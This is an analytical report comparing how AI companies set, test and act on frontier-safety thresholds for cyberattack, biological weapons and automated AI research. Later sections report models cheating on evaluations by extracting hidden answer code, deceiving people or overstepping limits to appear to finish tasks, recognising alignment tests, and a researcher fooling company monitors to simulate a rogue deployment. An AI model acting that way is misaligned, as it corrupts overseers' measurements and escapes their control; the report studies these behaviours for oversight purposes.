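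The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison with OpenAI. If progress runs at *k* times its normal pace for *m* months, effective scaling over that period is 9 raised to the power *k* × *m*/12. Three months of progress give about 1.7-fold scaling at the normal pace, 3-fold at Anthropic's doubled pace, and nearly 16-fold at OpenAI's fivefold pace. A full year at OpenAI's pace would give about 59,000-fold scaling. The ninefold figure is only Anthropic's illustration, and the real pace in 2024 may have been different, but the gap between the two tests is large at any plausible pace. A company that kept progressing three times as fast as normal would satisfy Anthropic's test without reaching OpenAI's pace, though it could still reach OpenAI's Critical level by building the superhuman research scientist.

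Google does not say how much acceleration is "substantial", so its threshold could be lower than Anthropic's, higher than OpenAI's or anywhere between them. Google's automation level is reached when a model could do the work of any one of its teams at roughly the cost of the people. Anthropic's is reached only when a model could replace its whole research staff, but the model could cost several times as much as the staff.

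In July 2026 Anthropic decided that AI tools would not meet its threshold if they only kept progress at its old speed while new ideas were running out. The tools would be responsible for most of the progress in this case, since it would have slowed to a crawl without them, but the slowdown and the help might continue to cancel each other out. Anthropic is trying to detect the point at which AI improves itself faster and faster, and it admits that this has been difficult to turn into a usable test. The same situation might well count as High at OpenAI, whose threshold is based on how much AI helps each researcher.

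Meta's measure makes sense for safety, since acceleration is most dangerous when nobody can keep track of the results. But it makes comparison with other companies harder. If Meta automated its testing, it could progress much faster before reaching its threshold, while a company with slow testers would reach the same threshold early.

### Risks that only some companies include

Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in ways that would reasonably result in severe harm. xAI lists manipulation among its four main risks but sets no threshold for it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. The blogger thezvi rejected that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepting that society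 has to handle many aspects of persuasion but holding that OpenAI was still responsible for its own models.

The companies' criteria for choosing which risks to track explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation that works slowly on many people is hard to measure and seldom immediate. Like OpenAI, Meta has no manipulation threshold, and it uses nearly the same criteria, though it doesn't list measurability separately. The criteria are similar because OpenAI drew partly on Meta's earlier framework, which it credits. Companies therefore do borrow from each other, and they can borrow reasons for excluding a risk.

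OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) said the voluntary policy remains the foundation of its approach.

There is more interest in misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but the companies describe quite different things:

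- Anthropic's threshold concerns sabotage. A system reaches it when people rely on it heavily and give it wide access, and when it is independent and devious enough that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. How Anthropic uses the model therefore matters as much as what the model can do.
- Google looks for stealth and awareness of the model's own situation. A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.
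- Meta starts from the company's means of control, and asks whether a model could defeat its safety tests or disable or evade its monitoring.
- OpenAI puts deliberate underperformance on tests, the undermining of safeguards and self-replication in "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds.

xAI trains against deception and flattery. Until 2026 it also had a limit here: xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. That was a very generous limit, and the new policy contains none.

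The companies also differ on nuclear and radiological weapons. Google groups them with biological and chemical weapons, and xAI also names them. OpenAI treats them as a research category, partly because the relevant information is classified. Anthropic and Meta set no threshold for them.

### A method for building a common floor

Anterola and colleagues, researchers at Brown University and the French AI safety center CeSIA, have tried to turn these varied thresholds into a common minimum standard. They argue that a company can adopt a weak or vague threshold and still appear to keep the same promises as its rivals, who then come under pressure to do the same. They want minimum thresholds to be measured in a shared way so that outsiders can check them. They worked mainly with thresholds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic and Google have since revised theirs.

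For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the common unit is expected harm. The method goes like this:

1. Divide the danger into kinds of attack, such as phishing or ransomware.
2. For each kind, multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does.
3. Do this once for a world without AI and once for a world with it, and subtract. Add up the differences.
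4. Multiply by a number for how the company releases the model. Ordinary public access through the company's servers counts as 1, tighter access as less, and open weights as more.

Anterola and colleagues assume that criminals would attempt 50,000 ransomware attacks on large companies a year without AI, and that half would succeed, each causing $4 million in harm. The baseline harm is therefore 50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion a year. They also assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would lead to 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of the extra attempts would succeed. This would add 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year to the baseline.

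The table applies the release numbers to that $12 billion, and gives the totals for all ten kinds of attack in the model.

| How the company releases the model | Multiplier for this attack | Added harm a year, this attack | Added harm a year, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
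| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.11 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | about 0 | about 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these yearly totals with a reference line of $1 billion, taken from a California law. The law applies the figure to a single incident, whereas the totals are made up mostly of small crimes. To get below the line, a company would have to cut the exposure from a Mythos-level model to about 1.5 percent of what public access creates. This gives an auditor something to measure when a company promises "trusted access". It also makes the release decision part of the threshold, which a pure capability threshold leaves out.

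### The provisional cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that is simpler than the calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could, at least sometimes, complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network using a fixed amount of computing. Higher levels would cover independently discovering software flaws and carrying out full attacks on well-defended targets.

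No model completed the full attack before 2026, but two models released in April 2026 have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 in its most recent evaluation, up from 3 of 10 in an earlier one. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, but the company still restricted access to Mythos Preview, the stronger model. Under a shared minimum standard, both companies would have had to meet the same requirements at the same time.

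The researchers chose most of the numbers behind the dollar figures themselves, as they acknowledge. The worldwide baseline of $500 billion a year comes from an outside estimate with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but they decided how to divide it among the ten kinds of attack. They also guessed the increases in attempts and the release multipliers. They estimate the chance of completing a ransomware attack at 8 percent in one place, by multiplying the chances of the separate stages, and elsewhere use the 60 percent from the simulated network. They acknowledge this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it.

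Some conclusions would hold even if the estimates were far off. The total for public access would fall below $1 billion only if the assumed increase in attacks were nearly 70 times too high. The calculation also omits the harm from existing criminals using the model. If their success rate also rose from 50 to 60 percent, the ransomware figure would be $32 billion rather than $12 billion. However, the calculation also omits the harm that AI could prevent by helping defenders. When Anterola and colleagues removed three quarters of the harm from phishing and other common attacks, where defensive AI is probably most useful, about $31 billion remained.

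The conclusion about vetted access is much less robust because it depends almost entirely on the guessed multipliers. If vetting kept criminals out only a third as well as the researchers assume, the total would be close to the $1 billion threshold.

A deeper problem is that the harm calculation does not support the proposed floor. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion in expected harm comes from kinds of attack that do not depend on completing the simulated break-in, so a model that failed all ten attempts would still far exceed the harm threshold. Anterola and colleagues answer that they based the floor on the jump from no completed attacks to some, and that it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That is a reasonable defense, but it means that expected harm did not determine the floor.

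The rule also has a statistical flaw. The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt cannot decide the result. But with the interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky attempt is enough. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of reaching the floor in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. The researchers would fix the number in advance but do not propose one.

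### Why there is no biological floor

The same formula does not work for biological weapons because almost none of its inputs can be observed. Cybercrime generates steady data on attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate at effectively zero. Experts can estimate how often a hypothetical attacker would succeed, but there is no record to check those estimates against.

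Models also help attackers more with some stages than with others. An attacker must complete every stage, so the chance of success cannot exceed the chance of completing the hardest one. If a stage that depends on physical skill succeeds one time in a hundred, even perfect advice about the others leaves the attacker with at most a 1 percent chance. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, which models already have plenty of. There is no available test that covers the whole process, that models can still improve on, and that several companies accept. The researchers add that laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening the physical barriers, so the hardest stage cannot be relied on as permanent protection.

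The researchers describe only what a future floor might look like. Experts would estimate a model's effect on each difficult stage of an attack, with a range of uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated cases. The model would reach the floor if it raised an attacker's overall chance of success by more than a set figure, such as a doubling, in at least a tenth of those cases. The estimates do not exist yet. The companies' wording is more alike in this field than in any other, but the researchers could not find a number for the floor.

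### The floor for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues based their proposed threshold on the minimum standard that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already accepted. The proposed minimum is AI progress at five times the trend rate for at least three months. They gave up on basing the threshold on expected harm because nobody can model the consequences of something that has never happened.

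Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can be compared by counting the extra progress each requires. A year at Anthropic's doubled pace yields two years' progress, 12 months more than normal. Three months at OpenAI's fivefold pace yields 15 months' progress, also 12 months more than normal. The two thresholds therefore match if OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 24 extra months of progress. Google's "substantially" is vague enough to fit either amount.

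The researchers measure the pace with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They divide a company's gain in score by the time between its models, then compare the result with its earlier trend. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 about 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the trend of about 16 and below the floor.

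This floor requires far fewer guesses than the cyber one, and outsiders could calculate it from public scores. It measures only the speed of progress, not the cause, so a company could reach it just by buying more chips. The researchers think faster progress may deserve a response whatever its cause. The delay is a bigger problem, because a new model's score reflects the speed of the work that produced it, before the model could help.

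The larger weakness comes from setting the floor at the least that everyone accepts. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a whole year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times what the researchers calculate for either Anthropic's threshold or OpenAI's, but it would never reach the floor. It would have met Anthropic's own condition on pace long before then. The company would reach a floor defined as 12 extra months of progress within any one year, but adopting that floor would require OpenAI to accept a stricter threshold than its own.

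## How companies test whether a threshold has been reached

Companies could agree on a threshold and still disagree about which models had reached it, because they have to rely on proxy tests and their own judgment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same steps. They choose the tests, try to get the model's best performance on them, leave a margin for error and then decide what the results mean. But their policies leave many of the details to the people doing the testing.

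### Substitute tests and full effort

Anthropic's biology tests illustrate the range of methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts probe the model and ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic scenario. It also ran separate automated tests for known and novel weapons. A newer automated test for novel weapons, in which the model designs RNA sequences, first appeared in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*. A model that does well on it has one skill that a weapons specialist might need. But no score on this test can establish whether a model has reached Anthropic's threshold, which is about replacing the specialist altogether, from designing an agent to spreading it.

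Google builds its tests, which it calls early warning evaluations, around specific attack scenarios. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not describe the company's tests in detail, according to the forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, so outsiders have to look for details in what OpenAI publishes about each model.

A poor setup can make a capable model look harmless. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when its harness condensed the earlier parts of a long session and kept the important details. Results also depend on the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government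 body that tests advanced models, raised the limit on its own simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest limit. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and an attacker with more money may get further.

Google's policy assumes that outsiders may work harder to bring out a dangerous ability than Google does when testing for it, so it calls for conservative tests. Google makes an exception for automated AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. In that area, it also looks at how much its own work has sped up. Anthropic once planned to spend a set share of computing power on elicitation but dropped the figure in 2024. Its current policy promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but doesn't specify how much.

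### Margins, verdicts and signatures

For each Critical Capability Level, Google sets an alert threshold that should be triggered if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. Google then studies the model more closely and draws up a response. If it decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was set in the wrong place, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google has corrected or loosened it unless they know the old and new settings.

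On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and it tightened security while testing continued. By the model's release on September 3, OpenAI had decided that it did meet the Critical threshold, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out has the same effect as a safety margin, because the company responds before it has proof.

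Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold for novel biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". If Anthropic had asked whether it could rule the capability out, it might have reached the opposite verdict on the same evidence. Anthropic then decided that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave it the same protections as an earlier Opus model. Relying on the Mythos 5 verdict saves work, but any mistake in that verdict carries over to Opus 5.

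If a company names a score in advance, outsiders can predict its decision and check it afterwards. When METR compared the policies in December 2025, it found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. xAI has since dropped its numerical limits on answering restricted questions and on dishonesty. Anthropic moved away from prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed often.

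The forum essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a rule for automated AI research under which OpenAI would halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passed two months. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The essay also makes the fair complaint that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

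But an independent body may not get a clear number either. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The result depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
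|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. The standard method would put the model far below the proposed limit, while the most generous one might put it above. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust, so it too weighed other evidence. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

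People inside the company make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the risk assessment and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must also approve it if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. OpenAI also leaves the decision to its leadership. Google does not name its decision-makers, which matters more because it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

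### When a new test is due

Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, though it may skip this for a low-risk release, such as to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google checks for such gains after rounds of further training, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, so a series of small improvements should eventually trigger a new assessment.

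Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all its released models. Between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. Its earlier schedule depended on growth in computing power as well as time. OpenAI's compliance document allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development.

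Companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, and the policies cover this unevenly. Anthropic's Risk Reports include an unreleased model if it poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, and they always include models that do large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses such risks. Because the deadline depends on when that determination is made, a company that was slow to examine a model could use it for longer without reporting on it.

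An internal model whose only new danger was biological would not trigger either of Anthropic's requirements. Google likewise requires a review of high-risk internal use for misalignment and automated research but not for misuse, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to prevent misuse by its own staff.

OpenAI's Critical thresholds apply to models still in development, and the company reached its first verdict on Astra almost four weeks before release. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. It plans to extend its framework across training as well as deployment.

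### What the companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, when they release major models. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) updated its card to note that it had revised some of its alignment tests and added the scores on the new versions in an appendix. Google DeepMind also reports on individual models. Google aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

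Unlike system cards, Risk Reports cover Anthropic's models together. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also describe any departures from the safeguards in the previous report. It cannot omit a significant risk just because rivals' models are equally dangerous. The public version must disclose every redaction, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusion.

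METR has reviewed sections of the February and August 2026 reports. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own later tests supported the conclusion and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

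The argument also relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Other companies would benefit from the same scrutiny but have not settled on this format. In summer 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wider set of tests and more varied outside testing, while Anthropic led the other five domains.

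### Two accounts of the same ability

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic tested how well their models could write exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI rated Astra Critical after comparing it with the company's written definition of that level. Astra scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench test and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anthropic wrote in the summary of its Mythos 5 system card that the model was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but only modestly above Mythos Preview, on tests of skills like exploit development. Anthropic has no cyber threshold against which to judge these results.

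These results do not show whether Mythos 5 would also count as Critical, because OpenAI judged its model against a definition, while Anthropic compared its model with its own earlier ones. Astra's perfect score helps little, since a test cannot measure how far a model's ability extends beyond a perfect score. A Mythos 5 score on ExploitGym would be more useful, but only if both companies had used comparable tools, budgets and scoring rules.

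For a fair comparison between models, OpenAI's playbook describes fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and running every model with the same harness or a small set of harnesses chosen beforehand. But a shared harness may lack something one of the models needs to do its best. A company checking a threshold wants the strongest performance it can get, which may require a custom setup. If it also wants a fair comparison, it would have to test the model both ways.

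### When outsiders test several companies

The broadest attempt at shared measurement so far is a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's access included each company's most capable internal models and nonpublic information about how the company used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

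METR divided its assessment into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether they would get away with it. For ability, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's infrastructure. For behavior, it collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. There were 44 in all, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To study monitoring, METR gathered information about the companies' systems, and one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model.

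The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. When tasks were hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The researcher at Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, as they would a model's reasoning.

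METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

One evaluator assessed four rival companies using the same set of questions, which no system card does. But the main conclusions are about the four companies as a group, so they do not show which company was better protected. Also, only Anthropic had a researcher attacking its monitors from inside.

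METR has since reused parts of the method. According to its *Updates*, it used the pilot's questionnaire again when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and in October 2026 it published an account of a similar three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring, carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes a second risk assessment exercise, which ran from August to October. When companies share an evaluator, its methods do seem to spread among them, but slowly and one company at a time.

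Outside review does not give companies a common threshold. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's definition of Critical, and it reviewed Anthropic's arguments about Anthropic's own threshold. The terms of review also differ between the two companies. Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on nonpublic information. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

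Government testers can produce results that are easier to compare. The UK AI Security Institute ran the same 32-step attack on a simulated company network with both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, though neither company's voluntary policy ties a safeguard to the result. The institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test OpenAI's models before or after release. Their work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, but it doesn't give the public a way to compare OpenAI's models with other companies'.

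Companies have occasionally tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results. The tests measured bad behavior such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, so they did not show whether any model had reached a capability threshold.

More outside testing also creates more chances for something to go wrong. Cyber tests sometimes require a company to lower a model's safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries.

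### Models that recognize a test

Every comparison assumes that a model behaves in the test much as it would elsewhere. OpenAI's playbook describes an experiment in which Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by suggesting that high scores might lead its developers to remove the ability being tested or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52 percent of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control versions. The model may therefore have answered honestly because it thought it was being tested.

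A model that holds back on a test will look further from a threshold than it is, while cheating can make it look closer. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. Two companies could therefore report very different scores for equally capable models if one company's testers checked for cheating more carefully than the other's.

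Testers need to read a model's reasoning to correct for either problem, and OpenAI has given METR and Apollo that access since GPT-5. The access helps less if the reasoning rarely mentions that the model may be undergoing a test. If another company's model mentions tests in only 5 percent of samples, it may detect fewer of them, or training may have taught it not to mention them.

METR raised a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this. But a later model that shows less misbehavior could be better behaved or just better at hiding it, and METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which from ordinary pre-release tests. They would need deep access to a company's internal systems, and comparing two companies would require that access at both.

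## What safeguards are promised, and what companies did when models reached a threshold

Finding that a model has reached a threshold matters only if the company must then act. The companies use much the same measures. They protect the model weights, use filters and monitoring to prevent misuse, and hold a model back if those protections are not ready. They differ more in how firmly they commit to these measures, as the wording of three companies' latest policies shows.

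| Company | Protecting weights | Preventing misuse | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "will maintain or improve on" its current protections | the same promise, though Anthropic "cannot make guarantees" | "will delay" in two situations, both limited to models past its threshold for automated AI research |
| OpenAI | "will require" a list of practices at the High level | "require" safeguards before outside release | "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards |
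| Google | "recommend" a security level for each critical level | outside release "only after" an internal body accepts the remaining risk | development may continue if Google judges the security adequate |

### Protecting model weights

Anthropic's current protections are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It promises at least these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. In May 2025, just before first applying ASL-3, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders and by employees working under a state's influence from what the standard's security measures must prevent. It reasoned that a biological catastrophe was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from a stolen model, and that few employees would be able to steal the model's weights.

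Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach its critical levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattack or manipulation. This starts from RAND's SL2, which should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Examples include background checks, a dedicated insider-threat team, and staff who hunt for intruders around the clock. On paper, Google therefore aims for stronger protection against disloyal employees than Anthropic does.

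*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, welcomes Security Level 2+ as a commitment to a higher standard. Google's own wording is softer and lets a model go ahead with less than the recommended security if Google judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches that of similar models elsewhere. Google can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

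Google does not recommend stronger security for models that pose biological risks because, it argues, the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft. But a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to people with no hacking ability. For cyberattack, Google argues that automated defense would limit the damage from a theft, so the benefit of stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

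OpenAI's promises are firmer, but their goals are less clearly defined. It will require practices such as multi-factor login, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, constant monitoring and regular outside audits. But it does not use RAND's scale or say how strong an attacker these practices should stop. An auditor could check whether several people had approved a change, but could not tell from the policy whether the practices together had to withstand a lone hacker or a criminal group with ten experienced members.

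Anthropic and Google agree most closely about the most dangerous models. Both think a model able to take over AI research needs security at about SL4, which should stop most operations by the leading state hacking groups. Neither promises to provide it alone. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, while its own plan for such models includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development. Google stresses that the whole field would have to adopt SL4. If each company waits for the others, such a model could arrive before any developer has that level of security.

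### Preventing misuse

The companies use several layers of protection for models that people access through their servers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers look for dangerous material that gets past the refusals. Staff and automated systems watch for patterns of abuse and can close accounts. Some trusted users, such as biologists at a known laboratory, may get exemptions.

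Of the three companies, only Anthropic sets a fixed minimum. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones it used under ASL-3. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and explain in a Safeguards Report how it has done so. OpenAI lists many possible safeguards but says the list is not a definitive checklist. Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In judging that risk, Google may consider whether another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards.

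These standards are hard to compare because "sufficiently" and "acceptable" are not defined numerically. Two companies could test the same filter, find that it stopped 95 percent of attacks, and reach opposite conclusions about whether that was enough. Anthropic avoids part of this problem because its minimum lets it compare a new classifier directly with the old one, but it still has to judge whether the old one was good enough for a more capable model.

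Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the method with its bug bounties for biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had published the goal, the deadline and the basis for comparison beforehand, which gives outsiders more to check than most of the more firmly worded promises do.

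### Promises to stop

Until February 2026 Anthropic was committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- All its competitors at the same level can make such an argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protection.

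Both promises apply only to models that have passed, or are about to pass, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that could design a new pathogen but could not automate research would trigger neither. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to it.

OpenAI's promise to halt is stricter, but its condition for resuming is odd. At the Critical level, OpenAI must stop further development until it has "specified" the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not written that standard when it published the policy in April 2025, and it expected to update the policy before any model reached the level. Read alone, the rule would let OpenAI resume development as soon as it had specified the safeguards, even if it had not yet implemented them. Another passage partly closes this gap by requiring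 safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

Google instead lets a model past a misuse threshold stay in development as long as its weights are secure enough, and requires misuse safeguards only before outside release. This makes sense for misuse, since the public cannot use an unreleased model. Google's safeguards against misalignment and automated AI research also cover high-risk internal use but not further development, which leaves a gap if a model misbehaves during training.

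Other companies' wording varied widely when METR compared it in December 2025. Meta wrote that it would "stop development" of a model at its critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. Amazon wrote that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards", and xAI described procedures it "may utilize". Meta and xAI have since replaced those versions of their frameworks.

### The biological precautions of 2025

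In mid-2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that might have reached a biological or chemical threshold. All three added protections without proof that their models were dangerous.

Anthropic was the first to act, with Claude Opus 4 on May 22. At the time, it was still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since 2024 it had also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below its thresholds. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, so it applied ASL-3 for the first time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the safeguards before it needed them, and its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them.

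The new filters targeted a narrow range of questions about weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Model weights are very large files, so the limit would slow a theft and give staff more time to notice it.

In June, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security. On July 17 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having reached that threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1. The model had reached the alert threshold for Google's CBRN level, and Google added precautions although it had not concluded that the model had reached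 the level itself.

In these cases, the three companies' practices converged before their written policies did. Within about ten weeks, all three had treated unresolved doubt about whether a model had reached a threshold as sufficient reason to add protections. Their thresholds described different things, as they still do, and their rules for handling doubt also differed. Anthropic's policy required it to act unless it could show that a model was safely below the threshold, while OpenAI's required it to start work on safeguards if a model appeared likely to cross the threshold.

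The frameworks had already become more alike on reporting in April 2025, when OpenAI's policy introduced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, which OpenAI noted paralleled Anthropic's. Agreement on security came later and remains looser. Google still recommended Security Level 2 for misuse risks in 2025 and moved to Security Level 2+ only in April 2026.

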